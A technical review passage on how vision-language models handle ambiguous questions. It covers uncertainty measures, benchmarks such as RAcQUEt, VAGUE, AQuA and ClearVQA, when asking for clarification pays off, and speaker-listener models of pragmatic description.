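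$$H(Y \mid X) = I(Y;C \mid X) + \mathbb{E}_C\big[H(Y \mid X, C)\big]$$

$X$ is the input, $C$ is the interpretation and $Y$ is the answer. Suppose someone asks "What colour is the cup?" and the model answers "blue" half the time and "red" half the time, which is 1 bit of uncertainty. The tester then asks about the left cup and the right cup separately. If the model is certain about each, the whole bit came from not knowing which cup the question was about. If there is only one cup and the light is poor, specifying the cup does not reduce the uncertainty.

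Comparing several models' answers can also help measure uncertainty. *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) argues that disagreement among one model's answers reveals ambiguity in the data, while disagreement between models reveals gaps in what a model has learned. A model that has firmly learned a mistake will repeat it in every sample, but another model may answer differently. The method fails if the models learned the same mistake from similar training data.

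### Why repeated sampling can miss visual ambiguity

Sampling varies the choice of words, but the image vectors stay the same. If those vectors point strongly to one interpretation, the model will give the same answer every time. *Visual Semantic Entropy* (Ta, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a bag that looks like a pouch. The model answered "pouch" in every sample, so its semantic entropy was low even though the answer was wrong. When the researchers altered the image slightly, the model also answered "bag" and "pocket".

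They tested this explanation on pictures that contradict what a model would expect, using only questions that the model had answered wrongly. They converted each image vector into probabilities over words and measured how spread out these were to gauge how definite the model's reading of the picture was. When the reading was definite, the sampled answers rarely varied. Adding noise to the image made the answers vary more, and the increase was statistically significant in three of the four combinations of model and dataset.

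Earlier methods also rephrased the question, but a model may change its answer because of the new wording and not because the picture is unclear. When Ta and colleagues varied both the question and the image for Qwen2.5-VL, on average 54.3 per cent of the answers in a group with the same meaning came from a single wording of the question. Only 38.8 per cent came from a single version of the image. Their own method, Visual Semantic Entropy (VSE), therefore keeps the question fixed:

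1. Get the model's normal answer to the original image.
2. Make ten copies of the image with slight random noise, and ask the same question about each.
3. Group the ten answers by meaning and choose the most typical answer in each group.
4. Calculate how much the typical answers differ, giving more weight to larger groups:

$$u = \sum_{k \neq k'} w_k\, w_{k'}\, d(p_k, p_{k'})$$

Here $w_k$ is the share of answers in group $k$, $p_k$ is that group's typical answer and $d$ is the difference in meaning between two answers. If six answers are "pouch", three are "bag" and one is "pocket", and any two of these words differ by 1, the score is 0.54. A higher score means the normal answer is more likely to be wrong.

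Ta and colleagues compared VSE with twelve earlier measures on A-OKVQA, a set of questions about photographs that require general knowledge. These are the AUC scores for five open models with 4 to 8 billion parameters:

| Model | Stated confidence | Semantic entropy | Best earlier method | VSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL | 0.635 | 0.702 | 0.774 | 0.783 |
| Gemma 3 | 0.654 | 0.732 | 0.732 | 0.778 |
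| LLaVA-NeXT | 0.580 | 0.622 | 0.651 | 0.724 |
| Qwen3-VL | 0.700 | 0.746 | 0.772 | 0.798 |
| InternVL3.5 | 0.630 | 0.775 | 0.781 | 0.792 |

VSE scored highest for every model, though some of the gains are small. The paper gives two different scores, 0.744 and 0.700, for one earlier method on the same model and dataset, a gap larger than three of VSE's five gains over the best earlier method. The evidence for adding noise to the image is stronger, since this alone raised ordinary semantic entropy from 0.702 to 0.761 for Qwen2.5-VL. On pictures chosen to mislead models, VSE raised the best score from 0.535 to 0.650 for Qwen2.5-VL, but only from 0.660 to 0.665 for Gemma 3.

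These scores measure how well VSE predicts mistakes, which is not quite the same as detecting ambiguity. A model can misread a picture of something unexpected even when the picture has only one correct reading. Noise may also expose general instability in the model. Ta and colleagues checked this by adding noise only to the objects mentioned in the question and answer, which gave an AUC of 0.791, and then only to the rest of the picture, which still gave 0.752. Noise may not help at all when the picture is clear but the question is ambiguous.

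### Questions that fit several things in a picture

For *RAcQUEt*, Testoni, Plank and Fernández (2024) wrote 500 ambiguous questions about real photographs, such as "What color is the bus?" for a picture with three buses. They avoided pictures in which one of the objects the question could refer to clearly stood out. These questions have no single right answer, so they sorted the models' replies into three classes. An explicit reply asks which bus is meant or describes more than one. An implicit reply, such as "The bus in the middle is blue", chooses one bus but shows which. A high-risk reply, such as "The bus is red", gives one answer without showing which bus it describes.

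Four people each answered 25 of the questions, and 91 per cent of their replies were explicit. About half of those explicit replies were clarifying questions, and half were descriptions of several things. Of the eight model versions tested, GPT-4o (2024) had the highest share of explicit replies, at 43.3 per cent. More than 79 per cent of the replies from the LLaVA models and Qwen-VL-Chat were high-risk. All the models' explicit replies were descriptions rather than clarifying questions.

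The comparison slightly favours the people, because they were told that some questions might be hard to understand without context and that the conversation could continue, while the models received only the question. When the researchers added "Let me know if you need further information to answer the question", explicit replies became more common for GPT-4o and LLaVA-34B but less common for Molmo 7B-D, and the models still hardly ever asked anything.

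In another experiment, three of the models were asked to reason step by step. GPT-4o mentioned that there were several candidates in 69 per cent of its replies, but no model's final answer was explicit more than 16.1 per cent of the time. In one case, GPT-4o noted that there were three aeroplanes and that the question did not specify which, then gave the colour of the middle one's tail. When models described only one thing, they chose the largest or the closest to the centre about 77 per cent of the time, compared with about half for a random choice.

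Testoni and colleagues also tested questions that suggest a stereotype. They generated 45 pictures of two people who differed in gender, ethnicity or disability, and asked the models questions such as "What is the rational person wearing?" Nothing in the picture shows which person is rational. GPT-4o, LLaVA-34B and Molmo 7B-D seldom acknowledged this. They usually described the person who fitted the stereotype, such as the man for "rational" or the wheelchair user for "heroic". Only Molmo, and only on gender, chose stereotypical and anti-stereotypical interpretations about equally often.

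The models could see both people. When the question was "What is the person wearing?", GPT-4o and Molmo gave explicit replies in all but one case. Adding the adjective made them treat an ambiguous question as a clear one. In RSA terms, the stereotype acts as the prior $P(s)$, the listener's expectation of whom the speaker means. A listener who relies on such a prior may sometimes guess the speaker's meaning correctly, but he also accepts the stereotype, and a short answer doesn't show this. The researchers did not test people on these questions.

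### Remarks that the scene makes clear

Asking the user to clarify isn't always the right response to an ambiguous phrase. *AQuA* (2026) sorts questions about pictures into four levels of ambiguity. If "this" obviously refers to the hot dog in the picture, the model should just answer. It should ask only when "this" could refer to too many things to list. A good test therefore includes cases in which the context makes the meaning clear.

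*VAGUE*, by Nam, Ahn and colleagues, is a test made up entirely of such cases. It has 1,677 scenes from films and first-person videos, each with an indirect remark to someone in the picture. In one, a speaker at a dimly lit dinner asks, "Hey person1, did someone forget to pay the electricity bill?" The speaker wants person1 to adjust the lamp. The wrong options are to check the bill, which takes the remark literally; to open curtains that aren't in the picture; and to check a candle, which belongs to a different scene. GPT-4o wrote the remarks and options, and people rated and filtered them.

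On a sample of 400 scenes, people chose the right option 94 per cent of the time. Qwen2.5-VL-72B did best of the twelve models from 2024 and 2025, scoring 72.3 per cent, while GPT-4o scored 62.3 per cent and Gemini 1.5 Pro 60.3 per cent. The most common mistake for most models was taking the remark literally, which accounted for 60 of Qwen's 111 errors but which people did only four times.

Part of the difficulty is recognising what is in the scene, not just working out what the speaker means. On VAGUE's film scenes, GPT-4o scored 65.1 per cent with the picture and 69.5 per cent with its own short caption instead, because it made fewer mistakes about what was in the scene. It scored 46.4 per cent with neither, well above the 25 per cent expected from guessing, so some answers could be worked out from the wording alone. VAGUE tests whether a model can resolve an ambiguity but not whether it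 notices one, because the model cannot ask for clarification or report a second reading.

### Telling a model to ask when it is uncertain

A reference game has a known right answer, so researchers can check whether a question was necessary. *Reference Games as a Testbed for the Alignment of Model Uncertainty* used three-by-three colour grids like those that Junker and colleagues had used. Each model saw three grids and a person's first description of one of them. In the baseline, it had to choose a grid, and the researchers sampled five answers. They took the most common answer as the model's choice and the share of samples that agreed with it as the model's confidence. In the second experiment, the prompt told the model that it must ask a clarifying question if it was uncertain. These are the results for 481 rounds, with models from 2025:

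| | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Qwen2.5-VL-72B | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline accuracy | 53% | 77% | 91% |
| Baseline confidence | 88% | 91% | 99% |
| Rounds in which it asked | 0% | 24% | 13% |
| Accuracy when it answered instead of asking | 46% | 73% | 94% |
| Baseline accuracy in the rounds where it asked | – | 78% | 71% |
| Baseline confidence in the rounds where it asked | – | 87% | 96% |

People found the right grid in 94 per cent of these rounds. GPT-5-mini asked questions mostly when it needed to, in 6 per cent of the easiest rounds and 17 per cent of the others. In the rounds where it asked, its baseline accuracy was 20 points lower, but its confidence, measured by agreement among its five sampled answers, was only 3 points lower. Its questions were therefore a better sign of difficulty than the agreement among its answers.

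The larger Qwen model asked about equally often at every level of difficulty, and in this sample it would have got 78 per cent of the rounds it asked about right without asking. On the full dataset, the link between asking and likely error was somewhat stronger, with a baseline accuracy of 63 per cent in the rounds where it asked and 71 per cent overall. Its average confidence based on token probabilities was 84 per cent, which was lower than its confidence based on samples but still above its accuracy. In the rounds where it asked, the token-based figure fell only to 77 per cent.

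One of the researchers then answered all 116 of Qwen's questions. Only 42 per cent of the questions addressed the actual problem, and many were as general as "Could you please clarify which grid you are referring to?" When a question didn't help, the researcher gave a clearer description of the grid. Even so, the model's accuracy across the rounds where it had asked a question fell from 77.6 to 74.1 per cent, while its confidence rose from 87.1 to 90.2. A test should therefore continue until the model has used the reply. The study also reports a relaxed accuracy, which counts asking a question as a correct answer, but a model that always asked would score 100 per cent on it.

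### When the model has to start the questioning

In *When Seeing Is Not Enough*, Wang and Rambow (2026) varied how much a model has to find out for itself. GPT-5.4 played a director with a set of target pictures, and another model had to find each target among 12 to 18 candidate pictures of dogs, baskets or tangrams. The director's information came from descriptions that people had used successfully with other people.

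In August 2026, Wang and Rambow reported results for eight models under four conditions. The model received the full description and could not ask anything, received it and could ask questions, received only its least informative detail and could ask questions, or received nothing and had to ask yes-or-no questions. These are the percentages of correct choices:

| Model | Full description, no questions | Full description, questions allowed | One detail, questions allowed | No description, yes-or-no questions |
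|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 87.5 | 89.9 | 89.0 | 56.7 |
| GPT-5.5 | 65.8 | 69.5 | 71.4 | 59.7 |
| GPT-5.4 | 66.1 | 69.4 | 65.5 | 43.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 67.8 | 65.3 | 54.5 | 37.9 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 56.0 | 60.0 | 58.4 | 26.4 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 48.8 | 50.5 | 44.0 | 23.9 |
| GPT-5.4-Mini | 47.9 | 49.0 | 37.1 | 13.5 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 33.6 | 35.0 | 35.3 | 21.6 |

Every model did worst when it had to start the questioning, even though it asked the most questions then. Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 recovered everything they needed from a single detail and a few questions, so they could ask useful questions once they had somewhere to start. Five yes-or-no questions could separate 18 pictures if each one halved the candidates, but such questions are hard to find for tangrams, and the director could also answer "unclear". People talked freely in the original games, so there is no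 human score for the yes-or-no version.

The number of questions matters less than their quality. Gemini 3.1 Pro asked more questions than GPT-5.5 but did slightly worse without a description. Reasoning may explain some of this, since GPT-5.5 by default reasons before it answers. On the tangrams, with the full description and questions allowed, turning reasoning on raised GPT-5.4's accuracy from 52.4 to about 61 per cent. GPT-5.4-Mini's rose from 17.3 to about 31 per cent, and that gain didn't come from asking more questions, since its average fell from 0.2 per picture to nearly zero.

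The models reported less confidence when they had less information, but they were still overconfident, especially when they had only one detail or no description. Li and colleagues found similar overconfidence about common ground in the MapTask. The models rarely revised their choices, and 26 of the 49 revisions corrected a mistake. GPT-5.4 made six revisions, none of which corrected a mistake, and its confidence rose by an average of 11 points. Wang and Rambow also calculated each model's expected calibration error, but it followed accuracy so closely (a correlation of −0.96) that it added little information. Models that always report high confidence have a larger calibration error when they are less accurate.

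### Telling the failures apart

Suppose that a photograph shows a red bus and a blue bus, equally prominent, and a model answers "What color is the bus?" with "The bus is red." Two further tests show what went wrong. In a separate prompt, the tester asks which buses the question could refer to. The tester also samples ten answers to the original question:

| Failure | Buses the model lists | Ten sampled answers |
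|---|---|---|
| It doesn't see the second reading | Only the red one | All "red" |
| It sees the second reading but is overconfident | Both | Nearly all "red" |
| It is uncertain but doesn't show it | Both | Some "red" and some "blue", none mentioning the other bus |

The list shows whether the model missed a reading. If it didn't, the samples show whether it is overconfident or is uncertain but doesn't express it. A tester with access to token probabilities can use them instead of the samples. Stated confidence is less useful, because a model that reports 95 per cent may be overconfident or may just be bad at reporting its uncertainty.

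Both tests have weaknesses. Asking for a list may draw attention to a bus the model would otherwise have ignored, so it helps to check whether the model's reasoning on the original question mentions both buses. Mixed answers may come from trouble seeing the colours. If so, they will stay mixed when the question specifies the bus on the left. The model may also give ten identical answers even when it is unsure about an unclear picture, and the noise in VSE can reveal that uncertainty.

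Judging whether a model is overconfident also requires knowing what speakers meant. If nine in ten people who ask about "the bus" mean the red one, a model that nearly always answers "red" is well calibrated. Reference games can test this, but RACQUET can't because it doesn't record what speakers meant. When GPT-4o reasoned step by step, it had seen the other candidates in at least 69 per cent of cases, but RACQUET can't show whether it was overconfident or failed to express its doubt. The smaller Qwen model's results in the colour-grid game are easier to interpret. It was 88 per cent confident and 53 per cent accurate, so it had little internal uncertainty to act on, and telling it to ask when uncertain had almost no effect.

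That instruction is more likely to work on a model whose samples are already mixed. *AmbiSteer* (2026) reports getting both clarifying questions and lists of candidates from VLMs without changing their weights, which suggests that some models can respond well to ambiguity but don't do so by default. Another option is to train a model to ask clarifying questions, but a model that doesn't detect the second bus must first learn to check for one.

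## Getting a model to answer, list the readings or ask

When "the small cup" could mean either of two cups, Omar can pick the more likely one, mention both or ask Ruth which she means. His best choice depends on how sure he is and how much trouble a question would cause her.

### When a question is worth its cost

Score a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0, and suppose that a question costs $c$ but always settles the matter. If the best reading has probability $p$, answering scores $p$ on average and asking scores $1-c$. The model should therefore ask when

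$$p < 1 - c$$

Let $c$ be 0.2, meaning the user would accept one wrong answer in five to avoid being asked. If the two readings are 60 and 40 per cent likely, answering scores 0.6 and asking scores 0.8, so the model should ask. If they are 90 and 10 per cent likely, answering scores 0.9, so the model should answer.

The rule works only if the model's estimate of $p$ is about right. If the model estimates that the best reading is 90 per cent likely when the true figure is 60, it will answer and score 0.6 on average, which is 0.2 less than it would have scored by asking. If it estimates 60 per cent when the true figure is 90, it will ask and score 0.8, which is 0.1 less than it would have averaged by answering. An error doesn't change the score when the estimate and the true value are on the same side of the 0.8 threshold.

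Some mistakes do more harm than others. If a wrong answer scores $-w$ instead of 0, the threshold for answering rises to $1 - c/(1+w)$. For a robot that could empty the wrong cup down the sink, $w$ might be 3. The threshold is then 0.95, so the robot should ask even when it puts 90% on one reading and 10% on the other.

Questions also fail sometimes. If a question resolves the ambiguity with probability $r$ and otherwise leaves the model with its best guess, asking is worthwhile only when $r(1-p) > c$. In the colour-grid game, only 42 per cent of the larger Qwen model's questions addressed the actual problem. If $r$ is 0.42 and the readings are split 60 to 40, asking scores 0.57, slightly less than the 0.60 the model would score by guessing.

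The third option is to list the readings: "The left cup is blue and the right one is red." The user gets her answer without replying. If each extra reading lowers the score by 0.05, a list of two scores 0.95, which beats a question and also beats a single answer unless $p$ is above 0.95. A list of six scores 0.75, so a question is better. Listing also requires the model to get every item right, and it doesn't suit requests for action, since a robot can't usefully carry out two readings of "throw that away".

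### Five ways to get the behaviour

The easiest method is to tell the model in its prompt to ask for clarification when a question is ambiguous. Jian, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Ask*, trained a model to do this on ClearVQA, a dataset of questions they had made ambiguous. Cao, Wen and Wang (2026), in *Clarify or Answer*, trained one component to decide whether to ask and another to write the clarifying question. *AQuA* trains a model to respond differently to each of four levels of ambiguity, and *AmbiSteer* changes a model's activations while it generates a reply.

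These main results come from different test sets, so small differences between rows mean little. For the first three rows, the rates on clear questions follow from the published precision and recall, because half of the test items were clear.

| Method and model | Asks or lists when it should | Does so when nothing is unclear | Do the questions resolve the ambiguity? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt alone, GPT-4o (2024) | 44% | 19% | Often too vague, according to human raters |
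| ClearVQA training, LLaVA-1.5-13B | 54% | 4% | Accuracy rises by 6.3 points after simulated replies |
| Separate decision and question, Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 83% | 43% | Yes for 88%, according to human raters |
| *AQuA* training, Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 82% (lists), 86% (asks) | At most 0.4%, or 23% if the wording is vague but the picture makes it clear | Not tested directly |
| *AmbiSteer*, three models with about 8 billion parameters | 74% | 17% | Not tested |

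### Prompting alone

A prompt needs no data or training, but its effect varies widely between models. In *AmbiSteer*'s tests, a one-line instruction led to the right kind of response for 55 to 66 per cent of items, depending on the model and dataset, compared with 50 per cent for a model that never asked a question or listed the readings. In *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (Li, Wu and Meng, 2026), models prompted on text questions either asked about every query or asked questions too vague to recover the missing information.

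GPT-4o's questions had the same weakness in the study by Jian and colleagues. The model tended to ask the user for more context, which left the user to work out what to add. Raters gave its questions an average clarity score of 1.03, compared with 1.68 for the trained 13-billion-parameter model. The questionnaire used a scale from 1 to 3, but one published average is 0.85, which is below the minimum, so the ranking is more reliable than the scores.

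Longer instructions help some models, but when *AQuA* described its four kinds of response to GPT-5, the model listed the readings in only 11 per cent of the cases that called for a list and asked a question in only 5 per cent of those that called for one. In a further test, GPT-5 judged and revised its own replies ten times, which raised the share of highly ambiguous questions it handled correctly from 3 to 19 per cent but took considerable time and computation.

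### ClearVQA: training a model to ask

Jian and colleagues started from clear questions with known answers and had GPT-4 make them unclear. It replaced a description with a vague phrase, removed part of what the user wanted to know, or introduced a misspelling such as "beers" for "bears". GPT-4 also wrote a question that would recover the original meaning. This produced 17,334 training items and, after volunteers filtered the test set, 4,025 test items.

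They first trained LLaVA-1.5 to imitate these clarifying questions, along with direct answers to clear questions. They then used preference training, which shows the model pairs of replies and makes the better one more probable. The better reply was a clarifying question if the user's question was ambiguous, and a direct answer rather than an unnecessary question if it was clear. Preference training raised the 13-billion-parameter model's rate of asking about ambiguous items from 45 to 54 per cent without making it ask more about clear ones.

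The trained model proposes a reading, as in "Are you referring to these colorful umbrellas?", and the user only has to say yes or no. GPT-4 played the user. With up to three such questions, the model's accuracy score was 37.9, compared with 31.6 when it had to answer at once. With a caption of the picture instead of the exchange, it scored 33.3, so most of the gain came from the questions rather than the extra text. On 400 ambiguous questions that people had written, the model asked less often (41 per cent of the time), and its score rose from 35.3 to 39.7. If its first guess at the meaning was wrong, it seldom proposed a substantially different one.

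The labels are less certain than they appear from these figures. The volunteers judged 96 per cent of the questions with a vague phrase to be ambiguous, but an annotator for *AmbiSteer* who checked 1,928 such questions from ClearVQA found only 52 per cent ambiguous and 33 per cent clear. The trained model may therefore have been right not to ask in some of the cases counted as failures.

### Deciding and asking as separate skills

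Cao and colleagues studied questions that can't be answered from the picture alone. For example, someone shows a photograph of a road and asks whether driving in the left lane is allowed, which depends on the country. Their dataset has 266 such questions and 266 clear ones, many of which are the same questions with the missing fact supplied.

They trained the question writer by reinforcement learning, rewarding questions that are short, mention the right kind of missing fact, differ from the user's own words, resemble a human-written question and lead to a reply that changes the answer. The first authors judged that 88 per cent of Qwen2.5-VL-7B's questions in a small sample resolved the ambiguity after this training, compared with 50 per cent when they only prompted the model. The remaining failures can be subtle. For the driving question, the trained system asked whether the road was one-way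 or two-way, and then gave the wrong answer.

The component that decides when to ask did less well. After training, it asked for clarification on 83 per cent of ambiguous items, up from 38, but also on 43 per cent of clear ones, up from 19. On ClearVQA, which it had not trained on, it asked for clarification on 81 per cent of the ambiguous questions and 75 per cent of the clear ones. Cao and colleagues conclude that it had learned general patterns for when to ask, but on these figures it had mostly learned to ask more often. Replacing its decisions with perfect ones raised Qwen2.5-VL-7B's final accuracy on ClearVQA from 34.5 to 41.8 per cent.

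### AQuA: a response for each level of ambiguity

*AQuA* sorts photographs into levels by how many objects stand out, based on their size and how close they are to the centre. If one object stands out, a question about "this" has an obvious answer. With two or three, the model should list them, and with five or more, it should ask. These boundaries are close to those in the worked example, where listing two readings was better than asking but listing six was not. GPT-5 wrote the questions and answers, and each level has 900 training items.

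People agreed with the scheme on clear questions, but less so on the others. The majority of three annotators chose the intended response for 32 of the 50 questions meant for a list of readings and 32 of the 50 meant for clarification.

The models first imitated the correct responses. They then went through reinforcement learning on 60 examples, which gave full reward for the right kind of response and 0.7 if it contained a factual error. These are the percentages of responses that matched the intended kind:

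| Model | Clear question | "This" is obvious from the picture | Two or three readings | Many readings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, no instructions | 89.7 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| GPT-5, told the four responses | 94.6 | 59.0 | 10.7 | 4.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, told the same | 99.1 | 8.0 | 10.7 | 30.1 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B, told the same | 99.8 | 5.9 | 17.1 | 46.1 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B, after imitation | 99.6 | 92.2 | 61.3 | 82.1 |
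| Qwen2.5-VL-3B, after reinforcement learning too | 99.6 | 77.0 | 82.2 | 86.3 |

The second column makes the untrained models look worse than they are, because a reply scores there only if it states what "this" refers to before giving the answer. A model that just gives the right toppings for the only hot dog in the picture gets no credit. The last two columns show real failures, and training fixed most of them in a model with 3 billion parameters.

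Reinforcement learning made the model list the readings more often when it should, but also made it treat questions as ambiguous when people did not. In one picture, people took a question about eyes to be about a cat, while the model also considered the eyes of a sculpture. Doubling the number of reinforcement examples raised the second column back to 86.4 per cent, but the third fell to 73.3. The trained model also made more factual errors, with 19 per cent of its replies inconsistent with the picture, compared with under 2 per cent of GPT-5's.

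*AQuA* tested whether clarification helps by giving the trained models a hint that identified the intended object in 100 highly ambiguous cases. The models then answered correctly 80 and 73 per cent of the time. GPT-5 wrote the hints to resolve the ambiguity regardless of what the models had asked, so the test shows that the models can use a good reply, but not that their questions would elicit one.

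### AmbiSteer: changing activations only when needed

*AmbiSteer* steers the model instead of retraining it. The steering direction is the average difference between the activations for replies that ask for clarification or list the readings and those for replies that commit to one reading. A probe on Qwen3-VL-8B's activations classifies each new question as ambiguous or clear, and the system steers the model towards asking or listing if the question is ambiguous and towards a single reading if it is clear.

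The push does little by itself. On ambiguous ClearVQA questions, Qwen3-VL asked 3 per cent of the time with the push alone, 44 per cent with a prompt alone and 92 per cent with both. But applying both to every question made the three models ask or list readings in 66 per cent of clear cases, compared with 86 per cent of ambiguous ones. Using the probe to choose the direction cut these rates to 17 and 74 per cent.

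The probe correctly classified 77 per cent of ClearVQA questions, while a classifier given only the words correctly classified 59 per cent. Qwen3-VL's activations therefore contain information about ambiguity that comes partly from the picture, which bears on the claim that VLMs lack a representation of ambiguity. Yet without a prompt, the model almost never asks. On *AQuA*'s questions, the words alone gave 84 per cent accuracy. *AQuA*'s clear questions never use words like "this", so a model trained on them may avoid unnecessary questions partly by relying on the wording.

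The automatic judge checked only that a reply contained a relevant clarifying question, so it is unknown how many of those questions would have helped. For lists, an annotator also checked the facts. Out of each model's replies to 50 ambiguous questions, 26 to 31 were proper lists that were factually consistent with the picture, and another 9 to 16 were lists with factual errors.

### How much over-asking matters

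These tests use equal numbers of clear and ambiguous questions, so they understate how much over-asking would matter in use. Suppose only one user question in ten is ambiguous. At *AmbiSteer*'s rates, if every interruption were a clarifying question, 100 user questions would lead to about 7 justified interruptions and 15 unnecessary ones. With $c$ at 0.2 and the two readings of an ambiguous question split 60 to 40, each justified interruption gains 0.2 and each unnecessary one loses 0.2, so a model that never asked would do better. The ClearVQA model would ask about 5 justified questions and 3 unnecessary ones, for a small net gain.

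These datasets can't test for another kind of over-asking. Their ambiguity labels depend only on what is in the picture, and nobody in them has a different view. If the cereal box hides one of two equally small cups from Ruth, "the small cup" looks ambiguous in the photograph from Omar's side, but she can only mean the one she sees. A model trained on these datasets might unnecessarily ask her which cup she means.

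### Why preference training may discourage questions

Developers usually have people compare two replies to the same message and train the model towards the one they prefer. Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024), in *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, suspect that this works against questions, because raters see only the reply and not the conversation that would follow. A guess that matches the rater's own reading can therefore look better than a question, which has not answered anything yet. In terms of the rule, the rater scores the guess at $p$ and the question at 0, so always prefers the guess.

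They tested this idea on text models with 7 or 8 billion parameters that always asked a question first. An existing reward model, trained on 3.8 million judgments of single replies, chose between possible questions. Training on its choices changed the models' answer scores by −0.6 to 2.4 points. When the choice depended instead on whether the model got the right answer after a simulated user replied, scores rose by 5.0 to 6.9 points. This shows that judgments of single replies are poor at picking useful questions. The experiment could not test whether such judgments make a model stop asking, since these models asked every time. A Llama 2 model trained by looking ahead was somewhat better than chance at deciding when to answer directly (61.9 per cent correct, against 55.4 for random decisions), but its decisions matched human labels of ambiguity hardly more often than random ones did (53.7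 against 52.1 per cent).

Shaikh, Gligorić and colleagues (2023) provide more direct evidence in *Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations*, where they had models write the next message in recorded conversations. In emotional-support conversations, people asked for clarification in 3 per cent of their messages and GPT-3.5 never did. They conclude that preference training makes models less likely to ask such questions. In a Mistral model, the training reduced questions asking for more detail from 20 to 16 per cent of messages, though the margins of error overlap. Requests for clarification went from 0.5 to 0.9 per cent, too few to show a change in either direction.

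The problem is probably what the training rewards, since Jian and colleagues used preference training to make a model ask more. Rewards can also make a model decline too often. *Abstain-R1* (2026) trained text models to decline unanswerable questions and explain what was missing. Without a penalty for declining answerable questions, the model declined them much more often and its accuracy on them fell sharply. Li and colleagues therefore use one reward for asking at the right time and another for how much the user's reply raises the probability of the right answer.

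### What tests with users show

In most of these studies, language models played the user. They always reply, however many questions they are asked, so these studies can show whether a question helps but not how much of a burden it would be to a person. Cao and colleagues name testing with people as an important next step. *CLARA* (2026) did include a user study, of a system that asks about vague commands before a VLM produces a visual result, and the results were closer to what people had intended. This is evidence that questions help when a request is vague, but it doesn't show how many questions people would tolerate.

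Researchers often estimate annoyance by counting questions. In *Asking What Matters* (2026), a model trained to ask about missing details in software tasks averaged 3.0 questions, compared with 5.1 for GPT-5, with similar success. *One More Turn, Less Regret* (2026) scores models on whether they ask useful questions and stop in time. GPT-4.1, which doesn't reason before replying, came second to Gemini 3.1 Pro on one of the paper's main measures. For questions about pictures, Jian and colleagues and Cao and colleagues found that the first question brought most of the benefit, so limiting models to one question would lose little.

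Counting questions still means treating them all as equally annoying, although answering a yes-or-no question about two cups takes less effort than explaining everything again. A builder could measure $c$ directly by having people use two versions of a system, one that asks and one that guesses, and varying how often the guesses are right. If people have no preference between the versions when the guesses are right 80 per cent of the time, $c$ is 0.2 for those users and that kind of question.

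## Building a listener into the speaker

A clarifying question takes effort from the listener, and a better description would often have made the question unnecessary. A speaker can produce better descriptions by testing them on a model of a listener. Each time it speaks, the system can draft several descriptions and keep the one the listener model interprets most accurately. Alternatively, developers can use the listener model only in training, as a source of rewards, so that the finished speaker works without it. The first method takes extra computation for every description. The second is fast in use but may require new training for a new kind of listener.

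### Drafting several descriptions and picking one

Andreas and Klein (2016), in *Reasoning about Pragmatics with Neural Listeners and Speakers*, used a game with two cartoon scenes, in which the system describes one scene and a person has to pick it out. The system chooses its description in three steps:

1. A speaker network trained on ordinary captions looks only at the target scene and proposes descriptions.
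2. A listener network looks at both scenes and estimates how likely each description is to lead to the target.
3. The system combines the two networks' probabilities into a score and picks the description with the highest one:

$$\text{score}(d) = p_S(d \mid t)^{\lambda}\; p_L(t \mid d)^{1-\lambda}$$

Here $d$ is a description, $t$ is the target scene, and $p_S$ and $p_L$ are the speaker's and the listener's probabilities. Andreas and Klein set $\lambda$ to 0.02, so the listener's estimate counts for nearly everything. The small weight on the speaker still matters. Suppose both scenes show an owl in a hat, but only the target has a tree. With some invented probabilities, the scores would be:

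| Description | Speaker's probability | Listener's probability | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| "the owl is wearing a hat" | 0.01 | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| "the owl is sitting in the tree" | 0.001 | 0.95 | 0.83 |
| "tree tree owl in" | 0.000000000001 | 0.97 | 0.56 |

The speaker alone would mention the hat, which doesn't help, and the listener alone would prefer the gibberish.

People picked the right scene from 81 per cent of the system's descriptions, compared with 64 per cent for the captioning network alone and 69 per cent for an earlier method that trained a speaker to contrast pictures. When the scenes differed by only one object, the figures were 68, 53 and 58 per cent.

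Two of the comparisons bear on whether the listener is necessary. In a preliminary test, a speaker that received only the objects missing from the other scene reached 78 per cent, against 83 for the full system. Mentioning what differs therefore accounts for most of the full system's score, but somebody has to list the objects in both scenes first. Andreas and Klein also trained a network to imitate the full system's descriptions without a listener, and it reached only 69 per cent. They suggest that the network was too simple or that its training pairs were too easy to tell apart. White and colleagues later got better results by training a speaker against a listener instead of having it imitate descriptions.

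*Colors in Context* (Monroe, Hawkins and colleagues, 2017) applied similar reasoning to games with three patches of colour, mainly to interpret descriptions. In one round, a player said "blue" to mean an ordinary blue, but the basic listener network gave a bright cyan patch a probability of 91 per cent. The pragmatic listener also took into account what else the speaker could have said. Because the cyan patch had several good descriptions and the ordinary blue had few, this listener gave the ordinary blue a probability of 68 per cent. Over the whole test, combining several such listeners raised accuracy from 85.1 to 87.0 per cent, compared with 91.1 per cent for people.

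Adding a listener hardly changed the colour speaker's descriptions. For example, they had the same average length as before, both for similar colours and for dissimilar ones. This is probably because the basic speaker was trained on descriptions by people who could see all three patches, so it could already contrast them. Andreas and Klein's captions, however, each described a single scene. Monroe and colleagues compared only the style of the descriptions, so it is unknown whether listeners would have understood the new ones better.

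Re-ranking can help more when a misunderstanding carries over into later steps. Fried, Andreas and Klein (2017), in *Unified Pragmatic Models for Generating and Following Instructions*, had a speaker propose up to 20 versions of each sentence in a series of instructions, and a model listener chose among them. In one case, the basic speaker told the listener to walk forward four times, and the new one added which intersection to look for, in case the listener had started out facing the wrong way. People then tried to follow 50 sets of instructions for each task. These are the percentages of attempts that ended correctly:

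| Task | Speaker alone | With a model listener | Instructions written by people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walking through hallways | 62.8 | 75.2 | 73.2 |
| Mixing coloured liquids | 29.3 | 75.3 | 83.3 |
| Moving figures in a scene | 31.3 | 69.3 | 78.0 |
| Rearranging shapes | 60.0 | 88.0 | 66.0 |

The speaker with a listener still did better than a speaker-only system with the same total number of networks. BLEU, which measures overlap with human wording, fell slightly on the hallway and liquid tasks, even though people followed the new instructions much better.

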